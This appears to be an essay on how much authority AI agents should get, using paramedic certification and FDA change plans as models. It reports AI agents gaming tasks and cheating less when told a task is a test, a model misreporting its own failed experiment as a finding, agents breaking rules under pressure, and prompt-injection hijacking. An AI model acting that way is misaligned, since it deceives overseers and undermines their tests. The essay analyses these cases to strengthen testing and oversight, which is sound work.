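It is hard to predict which tasks an update will break. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for warning signs across five updates and six sets of tests. The new model's confidence was the best guide for multiple-choice questions and simpler maths, but comparing the two versions' probabilities worked better for harder maths and code. A company therefore can't just check the answers the new version is unsure about.

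The effect of an update also depends on the software around the model. *AgentSPEX* (2026) compared two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus on a standard set of software bugs. With one coding agent's software, moving from version 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the share of bugs fixed from 76.8% to 75.6%, a drop that could easily be chance. With another agent's, it fell from 78.0% to 71.2%. The comparison may be biased, because the paper promotes a rival way of building agents. Still, a customer of the second agent would have lost performance by installing the newer model.

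For permissions, the more important issue is whether an agent keeps following its rules. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by running the same agent on three models from three developers. The agent's instructions said that rules were non-negotiable, and its stored memories described three occasions when it had resisted pressure to cut corners. In each run, the researchers first asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. They then gave it a workplace decision with a known correct answer and challenged its choice.

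Every model produced a strong commitment to comply in every run, but the models' final decisions differed. The agent complied in 97.1% of runs with Google's Gemma, 94.5% with DeepSeek and 93.8% with GLM, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Replacing Gemma with GLM would have roughly doubled the rate of violations, from 2.9% to 6.2%, even with the agent's rules unchanged. The gap between DeepSeek and GLM could be due to chance, and the gap between Gemma and DeepSeek was barely statistically significant.

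The written rules and memories raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 percentage points but made no clear difference to the other two models. Telling the agent that its model had changed and that it should hold to its principles did not help. Switching developers is a bigger change than most updates, so these figures may overstate the usual risk. But the promises were useless as a test, and Kang and colleagues sensibly advise operators to check what an agent does under pressure before changing its model.

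An agent can also get worse while its model stays the same. In 2026, Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code that hurt its work. LeadDev, a trade publication, reports that the company reduced the default amount of reasoning on March 4, introduced a bug on March 26 that repeatedly discarded the agent's earlier reasoning, and limited the agent's text between tool calls to 25 words on April 16. Anthropic reversed the word limit after four days. It acknowledged that, at first, neither its tests nor its staff's own use of the product had reproduced the problems customers were reporting.

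Ordinary software tests tend to miss such faults because they check whether a program runs, not how well the agent works. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) followed one coding agent through its releases. Two releases increased the amount of text the model processed by 139% and 182%, and that amount largely determines the cost. Both passed all the project's automated checks, including more than 300 tests.

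Checking each step of an agent's work can catch more. *AgentEval* (2026) describes a pilot in which a team loosened the wording of one instruction. The monitoring software detected that the agent had become worse at looking up accounts, which also affected its later steps, and the team restored the old wording within hours. But only eight of the pilot's 23 warnings were clearly genuine. Twelve were borderline and three were false alarms, so someone still had to investigate each one.

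There is also evidence that old decisions can still hold after an update. *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small programs that had helped one model would still help a larger model from the same company. The programs enlarge part of a screenshot before the model decides where to click. In three of four settings, keeping the earlier decisions about which programs to use worked as well as any alternative. However, no program clearly switched from helpful to harmful or the reverse, so the study could not show whether earlier decisions hold up when that happens, which is the case that matters most.

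### Training compared with updating

Ontario's health ministry announced version 5.4 of its medical directives on the day OpenAI began releasing its GPT-4o update. Hassberger (2025), in *Advanced Life Support Patient Care Standard (ALS PCS) Version 5.4*, asked ambulance services to make sure their staff were familiar with the changes, which took effect 39 days later. Ontario changed the rules for the same paramedics and gave them time to learn, but OpenAI changed the model itself, and its users had to work out for themselves what was different.

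An agent's rules can stay the same when its underlying model is replaced. The closest parallel among paramedics is a PCP training to become an ACP, because the worker changes too.

| | A PCP trains as an ACP | An agent's model is updated |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Usually the paramedic | Often the model's developer |
| Time taken | About a year of college, then at least 168 hours of consolidation | As little as a day |
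| Who changes | One person | Every copy that uses the new version |
| Earlier abilities | Mostly kept, though unused skills fade | Mostly kept or improved, but some may disappear at once |

The differences are a matter of degree. British Columbia requires its paramedics to train for the wider scope to keep their licences, so training isn't always voluntary. A company may choose a new model for its agent and spend months preparing. Still, in each row an update tends to give people less warning.

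Someone could reply that an updated agent can be treated like a new ACP, since paramedicine already deals with workers who change. A newly trained ACP can do things that the same person could not do a year earlier, and Ontario does not rely on their record as a PCP. They need a new authorization and a new period of consolidation.

This is a good reply, and it supports retesting an agent after an update. But the ACP's evaluation can concentrate on the new acts, because a person who learns to intubate rarely forgets how to take a blood pressure. After a model update, somebody also has to check the old tasks, including those the developer never intended to change. The new ACP also needs a medical director's authorization before performing the new acts, whereas a customer may discover an update only when the new version is already in use.

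An ACP also remembers being a PCP and can usually explain what they now do differently. An agent may keep notes from earlier work, but a new model can interpret them differently. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) recommends testing the new model on the old notes and keeping a protected copy of the original history. According to Kang and colleagues' summary of the experiment, notes in a fixed format transferred reliably. When the notes were compressed into ordinary prose, accuracy rose or fell by 9 to 13 points, depending on which model replaced which.

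### The FDA's change plans

A manufacturer normally needs new FDA authorization before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, it can instead submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA authorizes both, the manufacturer may make the planned changes without applying again.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts of a change control plan for AI devices. One of its hypothetical examples is software that monitors hospital patients' vital signs and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable.

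| Part of the plan | What it contains | For the alarm software |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A short list of specific changes | Retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release the new version, with pass marks set beforehand | False alarms must fall significantly, and the share of real emergencies detected must stay within a set margin of the original |
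| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others | Fewer false alarms, weighed against the risk of missing an emergency |

If the new version misses a pass mark, the manufacturer must record the failure and must not release the change. The manufacturer may test again only if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. The guidance also recommends comparing each new version with both its predecessor and the original device. Suppose a plan tolerates a loss of up to five points. Four updates that each lost three points could all pass against their predecessors, but comparing the last one with the original would show a loss of 12 points.

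Several kinds of change would fall outside a plan. The FDA gives these examples:

- After retraining, the alarm software can also predict that a patient will become unstable, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this.
- Software that analyzes photographs of skin starts using a heat-sensing camera, when the plan covered only ordinary ones.
- The same skin software goes to patients instead of healthcare providers.
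- The manufacturer of software that recommends ventilator settings makes a planned change, but judges the results against a different standard from the one in the plan.

Each would need a new application, and a change to the plan itself generally would too. The guidance isn't legally binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorized plan may be breaking the law. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarizes the FDA's August 2025 edition of the guidance, which keeps the same approach.

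An update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease from scans, shows what such a comparison looks like. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new versions on the same 300 patients. The research team included the manufacturer's staff. The new version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. It detected 44.6% of the patients who had the disease, up from 41.0%, and correctly ruled it out in 88.0% of the others, up from 86.6%. When the lung measurement is missing, the device uses the old version.

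The plan required evidence that neither figure had fallen by 10 percentage points or more, and the new version passed easily. The published results imply that the two versions disagreed about ten patients, and that the new version was right about eight of them and the old version about two. A company has to decide before an update how many correct diagnoses it will accept losing. A margin of 10 points is fairly generous, since a drop that large would have meant missing about eight more of the 83 patients with the disease.

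Few manufacturers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025 had one. The study did not establish why. Manufacturers don't need a plan if they leave the model unchanged, and *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI, notes that they generally lock their models once a device is on the market.

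### Change plans for general-purpose agents

A change plan works best when a device has one purpose and its manufacturer controls the model. But users may ask a general-purpose agent for almost anything, and the company that deploys it often rents the model from a developer that doesn't reveal exactly what it changed.

European law has a similar limit. The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a substantial modification, unless the provider defined that change in advance. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the law does not specify how detailed the definition must be. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* adds that developers of innovative systems often cannot foresee their changes when they apply. An FDA plan also does not permit "unrestricted model replacement", according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven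 biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, yet many agent updates replace the whole model.

A company could still write a plan for one of an agent's jobs. An online shop may not know how a developer has changed a model, but it knows how its own refunds should work. Its plan could cover any newer version of the same developer's model, as long as the tools and the refund limit stay the same. Each new version could be tested on past refund requests, with a maximum number of new errors allowed. It could also be tested on a set of fraudulent requests, which it must refuse. A new tool, a higher refund limit or a different developer's model would fall outside the plan and need a manager's decision.

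Utah could ask the same of Doctronic before the company tunes its system to approve more renewals. A plan could require the company to run the tuned version on the cases the current version referred, and have physicians judge every renewal the tuned version would newly approve.

New abilities are harder to handle than lost ones. They change little when an agent's tools are narrow, because an agent that can only look up orders is still limited to that after its model improves. But if an agent may run any code it writes, a more capable model can do more with the same permission, and might get around a restriction that the old version never got past. After an update, companies should therefore test agents with broad tools for new abilities as well as for tasks they no longer do well.

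A change plan might not have stopped the GPT-4o update. The impact assessment would have required OpenAI to consider the combined effect of its changes, which might have helped. But a plan's pass marks cover only the faults someone thought to include, and OpenAI's tests did not cover sycophancy. Its best warning was its testers' vague unease. A good plan for an agent should let a person who has worked with the new version delay its release without having to name a fault.

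### An agent with 2,000 clean runs

Suppose the shop's agent has handled 2,000 refunds without an error. By the 3/*n* rule, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is 0.15%. The developer then updates the model. Unless the shop knows that the new version behaves the same way, the bound applies only to the old one. The shop could respond in three ways.

It could keep the agent's tier and watch for complaints. It could reset the tier, so that staff approve every refund until the new version has its own 2,000 clean runs. Or it could retest the new version on the 2,000 recorded requests, with payments switched off, and then have staff approve its first 100 real refunds.

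To compare the costs, suppose that one update in 20 introduces a fault that makes 2% of refunds wrong. The agent handles 300 refunds a day, each wrong refund costs $40, and the shop would take ten days to notice the fault from complaints. Checking a refund takes a staff member one minute and costs 50 cents. These figures are invented, but the choice depends on these quantities.

| | Refunds that staff check | Staff cost per update | Average loss from an unnoticed fault | Time before the agent works alone |
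|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the tier | None | $0 | $120 | None |
| Reset | 2,000 | $1,000 | Close to $0 | About a week |
| Retest, then supervise | About 160 | $80 | Close to $0 for faults that the old cases reveal | Under a day |

Sixty wrong refunds over ten days would cost $2,400, and multiplying that by the one-in-20 chance of a fault gives the $120. In the retest, staff read only the cases that the new version decided differently. The table assumes about 60 of these, and a version that behaved very differently would take longer to check. The other 100 checks are the supervised refunds.

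Retesting is cheaper than keeping the tier here, but not by much, because wrong refunds are cheap. If each wrong refund cost less than about $27, the shop would save money by keeping the tier and accepting the occasional bad update. At $400 each, keeping the tier would lose $1,200 per update on average, more than a full reset costs.

Resetting after each update is also a problem for uncommon tasks. At 20 refunds a week, an agent would need almost two years to complete 2,000 clean runs. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so an agent that started again each time would never finish. Staff would also be approving almost everything they saw, which encourages approval fatigue.

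The two stages of the retest catch different faults. If the new version mishandles partial returns, and those make up 2% of the recorded requests, about 40 errors will appear in the replay. The 100 supervised refunds alone would have a 13% chance of containing no such error. After finding the fault, the shop could require approval for partial returns and let the agent handle other refunds. But if the fault concerns gift cards, which the shop has only just begun selling, the replay cannot reveal the fault and the supervised period might. A paramedic's consolidation can be short because of prior evidence, and the replay provides some of that evidence for an agent.

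Replaying old cases has limits. The shop has to restore each order to its state before the refund, or the data given to the new version will show that the customer already has the money. If the new version's output includes a question that the old one's didn't, the record contains no answer. Zhang and colleagues found a similar weakness when they gave a new model the enlarged views that an old model had chosen. The results were misleading mainly when the old model had chosen the wrong area to enlarge. Even so, in their study, replay alone led to decisions at least as good as those from methods that added a limited number of fresh runs.

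Some proposals are stricter. *Recursive Governance* (2026) would suspend an agent as soon as its model's version changed, discard the record of its normal behaviour, and reinstate it only after validating it again. It allows no exceptions for agents in its first two tiers. That is reasonable for an agent that could do serious harm, but suspending a refund agent would leave customers waiting when staff could approve its decisions for a while instead.

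*AgentDevel* (2026) instead treats each new version of an agent as a candidate. It compares the candidate with the current version case by case, with particular attention to tasks that the current version passes and the candidate fails, and discards the candidate if it does not meet the standard. The current version stays in use in the meantime. This is the better default if the company can keep the current version running.

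Anthropic's 25-word limit suggests that a small edit to an agent's instructions should also trigger a retest, but a company that edits its instructions every day can't supervise 100 refunds each time. It could run the replay automatically after every change and add a supervised period only when the model changes or more than a few decisions differ in the replay.

### Version pinning and forced retirement

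Version pinning means requesting a specific version of a model, usually identified by a date, instead of whichever version is current. It lets customers decide when to update. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), which concerns industrial equipment, recommends recording the pinned version with every decision the agent makes. If something goes wrong, investigators then know which version was in use.

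A model can change even when its pinned name stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 services that provide models to other companies' software. Over more than four months, the checks detected 37 suspected changes at 29 of the services and none at the other 160. Almost all the suspected changes involved open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so the companies hosting them had probably changed how they ran them. One host said it made changes regularly but would not give details.

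*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) found less stability. Of 40 models that were supposed to be frozen, only eight kept a steady answer length. This is weaker evidence of hidden changes, because people may have started asking different kinds of questions, and the analysis could adjust for only some of the differences.

Pinning still seems better than using whatever version a public website offers. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* repeatedly tested how strongly xAI's model Grok 4 endorsed a piece of racist pseudo-science. On the website, its average score rose from 33 to 71 in two weeks, with no announced version change. Through the interface for software developers, the average stayed at about 25.

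A company also needs to pin more than the model. The three changes that made Claude Code worse were to its settings, its software and its instructions, so a customer who had pinned the model could still have been affected. Feng and colleagues' proposed certificates cover more than the model for the same reason. A customer can rerun a few recorded cases every day to detect unannounced changes.

A pinned model keeps its known faults, while the websites and software it works with continue to change. Pinning also usually only postpones an update, because developers eventually stop running old models. Kang and colleagues list such retirements among the routine reasons for replacing an agent's model. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep it indefinitely, but has to maintain it.

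A company that rents its model should start testing the replacement while both versions are available. For a few weeks, the old version could make the real decisions while the new one receives the same requests with its tools switched off, and staff could compare their responses. This would also test the new version on recent kinds of requests that are missing from older records. Until staff are satisfied with the new version, the company can return to the old one, as OpenAI did.

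That option ends when the old version is retired. British Columbia repeatedly extended its deadline when paramedics had not finished their training, but a customer cannot count on a model's developer to do the same. If the replacement has not passed by the retirement date, the company should put it in a narrower tier, limited to the tasks it has passed, and have staff approve or take over the rest. The company therefore needs to keep enough staff who can still do the work.

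## Copies, hijacking and tests: where an agent is unlike a paramedic

Even an agent whose model never changed would differ from a paramedic in ways that affect how much authority it should have. It may do hard tasks well and easier ones badly. All its copies can share one mistake, an outsider can take control of it, and it may behave differently when it recognizes a test. It also has no livelihood to lose. People have some version of most of these weaknesses, and in several cases the difference between agents and people is smaller than it first appears.

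### Hard tasks and easy ones

Paramedic levels are based on the assumption that someone who can do the harder act can also do the easier one. In Ontario this is mostly true because an ACP has to qualify as a PCP first, and so learns to take a blood pressure before learning to place a breathing tube. Developers don't train AI models in that order, and a model that does much harder work can still fail at a task that people find easy.

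Epoch AI, a research group, tested six recent models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks and Fable scored 17 points higher. A company that promoted agents by the index would have put both in the same permission tier.

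*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a strange failure in an earlier round of the same project. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them so little room to write that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. It had done the advanced part of the job, designing and running an experiment, but missed the basic step of checking whether the equipment worked.

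Even a model that leads overall can trail in a particular subject. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's overall index with 166 points to 164 for Fable 5.1. It set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 164 to 167 in software engineering. Neither model is a level above the other the way an ACP is above a PCP.

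The remaining gaps are often in judgment. Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, asked Fable 5.2 to turn W. H. Auden's notoriously hard 1941 literature course into a website. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) estimates that the result would have taken people months, and he found no major errors in it. But the first version was dull and the second was childish. When Mollick asked why a poem's rhythm mattered, the model wrote confident readings without considering what Auden had said about the poem. It fixed each problem within minutes of being told, but didn't notice any of them itself. Mollick isn't sure how much the instructions were to blame.

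Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, similarly complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, though it fits Epoch's scores. In an online shop, such an agent might find an obscure fault in the payment software and still refund a customer who had asked for an exchange.

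Paramedics' abilities are uneven too. In the OPALS studies, paramedics intubated cardiac arrest patients far more reliably than injured ones. Models' abilities are not random, and can follow the order of difficulty we would expect in a person. Fable 5.1 could usually complete a basic chart-making task in one try, so Epoch dropped that task from its tests, but a more demanding graphic from the same model came out cluttered.

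Hong and colleagues found that the models generally did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. This suggests ordering an agent's permissions by how precisely someone can specify each task, which is probably a better guide than how advanced the task looks, a poor one. The finding also means that success at a difficult task can't replace tests of the simpler tasks in the same tier. Testing every act separately would be impractical for a paramedic but is fairly easy for an agent, so uneven ability is more a reason to test each skill than to give up on tiers.

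### 500 paramedics and 500 copies

If 500 paramedics each have an independent 1% chance of holding a particular misconception, such as believing that a drug is safe for patients it can harm, about five will hold it. The chance that more than 15 do is below one in 10,000, and the chance that all of them do is too small to matter.

If the model behind 500 copies of one AI agent has a 1% chance of the same misconception, there is a 99% chance that no copy has it and a 1% chance that all 500 do. The average number of copies with the misconception is again five.

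If harm were proportional to the number of mistakes, the two groups would be equally dangerous in the long run. The worst case matters when 500 simultaneous mistakes do more than a hundred times as much harm as five. A region's hospitals could probably treat five extra poisoned patients in a day, but not 500. A shop can absorb a few wrong refunds an hour, but might run out of cash if every copy of its agent made them.

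Copies are also useless as a check on one another's misconceptions. If a paramedic and an agent each have a one in 100 chance of holding a particular misconception, the chance that two independent paramedics both hold it is one in 10,000, but the chance that two copies of the agent both hold it is still one in 100. Copies write different things because they see different conversations and because models generate text partly at random, so a misconception that all of them hold may show up in only some cases.

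The comparison flatters the paramedics, however. Real paramedics attend the same colleges, follow the same medical directives and pick up habits from their partners. If *r* is the correlation between any two workers, *p* is the chance that one of them holds the misconception and *n* is the number of workers, the variance in how many hold it is:

*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*]

The standard deviation, which is the square root of this, measures how far the number typically strays from the average of five.

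*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives rough values for *r*. It compared forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

| Correlation between workers | Average number with the misconception | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 5 | 2 |
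| 0.1 (low end for human forecasters) | 5 | 16 |
| 0.3 (high end for human forecasters) | 5 | 27 |
| 0.77 (three different models) | 5 | 44 |
| 1 (identical copies) | 5 | 50 |

The table shows that even a little correlation removes much of the protection that comes from having many workers. The copies' spread is more than 20 times that of independent workers, but only two or three times that of people who resemble one another as much as those forecasters did. However, errors in forecasting are not the same as misconceptions about drugs, and newer models may differ from the three discussed here.

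### Would a mix of models help?

A company could run several different models so that they don't all fail together, but the last two rows of the table suggest that this helps less than it should. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when different companies built them, so the problem could grow as models improve.

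Voting doesn't solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but voting couldn't identify which one.

Human candidates would also agree on wrong answers more often than random guessing implies, because wrong answers on multiple-choice tests are often written to tempt people. Neither study measured how much more often. Shared errors may also be narrower than they look. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested whether errors cluster across questions that depend on the same missing knowledge, and found little sign of this when a model answered each question independently.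 Errors clustered when every question in a run came with the same worked examples or the same random seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices. An organization that gives all its agents identical instructions may therefore add a source of shared mistakes.

Correlation also weakens automated review. Kim and colleagues found that a model overrates less accurate models when grading them, because it marks their mistakes as correct wherever it would have made the same ones. The effect was often stronger for models from the same company. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex rely on a second model from the same company to review risky actions. The reviewer may still catch many of these, as Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands suggested, but a company shouldn't treat its review as independent.

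Companies that use similar models can also all reject the same person. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have received no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen AI model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit, so the 20% figure doesn't measure how many were treated unfairly. But the result shows why a customer or patient whom one agent wrongly refuses may be refused by others too.

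### When the directive is wrong

Defenders of AI agents can point out that a faulty medical directive misleads every paramedic at once. Ontario's directive, for example, gave the wrong doses for children exposed to nerve agents until the ministry corrected it in 2024. Paramedicine already accepts some risk of shared error in return for consistent treatment.

This is a strong reply, but it leaves out that a paramedic's training is partly separate from the directive. A paramedic who sees an implausible dose can question it, call a physician, or depart from the directive and record why. An agent may also object to a bad rule, but its copies will tend to object or comply together. Paramedics' training is a weaker safeguard for rare drugs, since few of them are likely to remember the right dose of a nerve agent antidote for a child.

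Shared faults do have the advantage of being easier to find. Suppose the misconception causes an error in 5% of the cases handled by anyone who has it, and a supervisor reads 100 cases chosen at random from the whole workforce. If five of 500 paramedics have it, the supervisor has about a 5% chance of seeing at least one of these errors. If all 500 copies have it, the chance is over 99%. One correction can repair every copy, while the service would have to find and retrain each of the five paramedics.

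That advantage is most useful before any damage is done. A shop could give a new permission to ten copies for a week, read a sample of their work and only then extend the permission to the other 490. It could also limit the total that all copies may refund in an hour, because 500 copies that each stay within a $200 limit can still lose $100,000 in one round of refunds.

### Hijacking

An attacker can sometimes take over an agent's authority by controlling what it reads. The agent's model receives the company's rules, the user's request and any emails or web pages as one stream of text. If a stranger's email includes text that looks like an instruction, the model may follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests, lists it under robustness.

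People can also lie to a paramedic. A relative who hides an allergy or invents a symptom might lead the paramedic to give the wrong treatment. But the paramedic knows that the relative is not the medical director, however official the relative sounds. An agent has to infer from the text which parts carry authority, and its training makes the right inference likely but not certain.

Handling 300 refunds for honest customers is little evidence of how an agent will respond to a hostile one. An attacker can also choose the input and keep trying. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A paramedic who heard a third version of the same trick would probably tell a supervisor, but an agent that starts each conversation afresh has no memory of the earlier ones.

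In October 2026, hackers who had gained the use of an internal AI tool at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency. Constantin (2026) summarizes the company's findings in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*. The attackers spent five months getting into employees' computers. They then used a compromised computer and the AI tool to take control of the systems of two developers who worked on the exchange's wallets, and the theft followed nine days later. US agencies blamed a North Korean group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*), but North Korea has denied it.

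Constantin does not describe hostile text redirecting the tool, so the theft is weak evidence about prompt injection. It is better evidence of the simpler problem that anyone who controls the account or computer an agent works from can use the agent's authority. By contrast, a thief who steals a paramedic's uniform does not acquire the paramedic's certification or skill.

The same case also supports a defence of agents, because the attackers deceived people first. One engineer downloaded a compromised tool, and another went through several rounds of interviews with a fake company. Attackers were getting in through human staff with wide access long before those staff had AI tools, and much of this attack used the same older methods.

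Both points are reasons to give people and agents only the access their work requires. Binance has announced that it will do this for its staff. EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026) reports that the exchange had loosened some permissions during the year as it promoted AI use. This report does not establish that the looser permissions made the theft possible, but an AI tool that works through an employee's account will usually inherit the employee's access.

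For agents, the permission tier should also depend on who can write to them. An agent that reads only the shop's own stock records can safely have wider powers than one that reads messages from strangers. If the second agent needs to issue refunds, the payment program could accept only refunds to the card used for the purchase, a limit that holds even if the agent doesn't recognize a trick. A customer who hijacked the agent might then get back what they had spent, but could not send the shop's money to someone else.

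### Behaving differently in a test

Models can sometimes recognize that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Anthropic measures it by examining a model's internal activity during simulated conversations and judging whether the model treated the situation as a test in a way that shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this was true of 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The essay objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much the awareness changed the model's behavior. The model might have behaved much better than it otherwise would, or slightly worse.

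One small experiment measured the difference. A researcher who writes as peralice gave Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat, and the model cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days and tested only one added sentence, which peralice chose as the most telling change from an earlier experiment.

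Fable 5.2 had looked unusually honest on the rest of peralice's benchmark, cheating in about 10% of runs on average, compared with about 30% for the next-best model. At first peralice suspected that the automated graders were flagging honest work by mistake. But the numbers the model reported using differed slightly from those in its code, which a person skimming the results would have missed.

Developers take the problem seriously. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra document has separate parts on "metagaming" in evaluations and in training. The term means, roughly, the tendency to reason about how a test works instead of just doing the task. The document also covers outside evaluations by the UK government's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. Tests can reveal trouble even if models recognize some of them. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of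 the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" because of incidents involving models in cybersecurity evaluations.

Evaluation awareness weakens the shop's replay described earlier, in which a new model version decides 2,000 recorded refunds with payments switched off. Old dates and payments that never arrive could reveal that the requests aren't real. If the replay understated the error rate by the same factor as in peralice's experiment, the upper bound would be about 0.7% instead of 0.15%. Honest mistakes may not depend on whether the model recognizes a test, so there is no particular reason to expect the same factor, and deliberate shortcuts are the larger worry.

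People also behave better when somebody is watching. A paramedic who inserts a tube into a mannequin in front of an examiner knows it is a test, and may be less careful on a real call at four in the morning. Partly for this reason, Ontario doesn't rely on tests alone. Its base hospital programs also audit the records of real calls.

Companies can do the same with agents, and in two respects they can do better. Software can record every action an agent takes, while a paramedic's report contains only what the paramedic wrote down. A company can also run the same task hundreds of times, with and without a hint that it is a test, and measure how much the agent's behaviour changes. This would not work with a paramedic, who would remember the earlier attempts. The company could then make a small difference a condition of promotion, so that an agent that behaves well only when given the hint stays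 in a narrow tier.

Telling Fable 5.2 that every task is a test would have prevented most of the cheating in peralice's experiment, but it had almost no effect on the previous version, and the next one may learn to ignore it. An agent that believes every task is a test might also take risks with real money. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude should behave the same whether or not it is being tested, and assume that the consequences may be real. That is the right aim, even though Fable 5.2 did not meet it in this experiment.

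A better approach is to keep the agent from knowing which of its real decisions someone will check. The shop could send the agent the same response whether a refund has gone out or is waiting for staff approval. The agent's behaviour under supervision would then be better evidence of how it behaves unsupervised.

### Who pays for a mistake

A medical director who withdraws a paramedic's certification protects patients from that paramedic, and the prospect of losing certification gives every other paramedic a reason to be careful. Demoting an agent protects people very well, since one change can restrict every copy within minutes. It does not deter mistakes, because the agent loses no income or reputation, although a developer can repair the model by training it to avoid the mistake.

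Any penalty therefore has to fall on the company that developed the agent or the one that deployed it, and this can work. The day after the Binance theft, Binance promised in its *Security Incident Update* to cover all losses from an emergency fund and the company's own money. Partners had frozen some of the stolen assets, but by Constantin's figures well over $3 billion was still missing in early November. Customers of a company that can pay such a sum are better protected than patients whose only remedy is that a paramedic loses a job.

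Few companies have that much money, and Binance chose to pay before any court considered the matter. Suppose a small shop gives its agent free access to customers' personal data. This saves $20,000 a year in staff time and creates a 1% annual chance of a leak that would cost the customers $5 million. The expected harm is $50,000 a year, so the permission isn't worth granting. But if the shop has only $400,000, that is the most it can lose, so its own expected loss is $4,000 a year and granting the permission looks profitable.

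Compulsory insurance would correct this. An insurer that had to cover the full $5 million would charge at least $50,000 a year, and the shop would probably decide to keep a person in charge of the data. The insurer would also have a reason to ask what the agent can access and who approves its actions. Utah did not require Doctronic to carry insurance for its prescription system.

One advantage of holding a company responsible, rather than punishing a worker, is that the company usually made the decision that mattered. It chose the agent's tools and decided which actions needed approval. Disciplining a paramedic for a mistake that began with a bad directive or an exhausting schedule would leave the cause in place, and fear of discipline may discourage people from reporting errors. A deployer that is held liable can change the agent's permissions. Blame is harder to divide when the deployer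 rents the model from a developer, since each can argue that the other caused the failure. A contract between them could settle this beforehand, as long as it doesn't leave the injured customer to work out who is responsible.

A company's liability doesn't put anyone at the scene who has a personal reason to refuse. If a physician tells a primary care paramedic to exceed their scope, the paramedic has to decline, and knows they could lose their certification by complying. An agent under similar pressure has only its training to rely on, and a hijacked agent may not have even that, so the software around the agent has to block actions outside its permissions.

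A company can restore part of the personal stake by naming an employee who approves each agent's permissions and answers for the results. This is fair only if the employee can see the agent's records and stop the agent without asking anyone, because otherwise they would mostly be there to take the blame. Ontario's medical directors risk their own licences for what paramedics do, but they can also deactivate a paramedic the same day.
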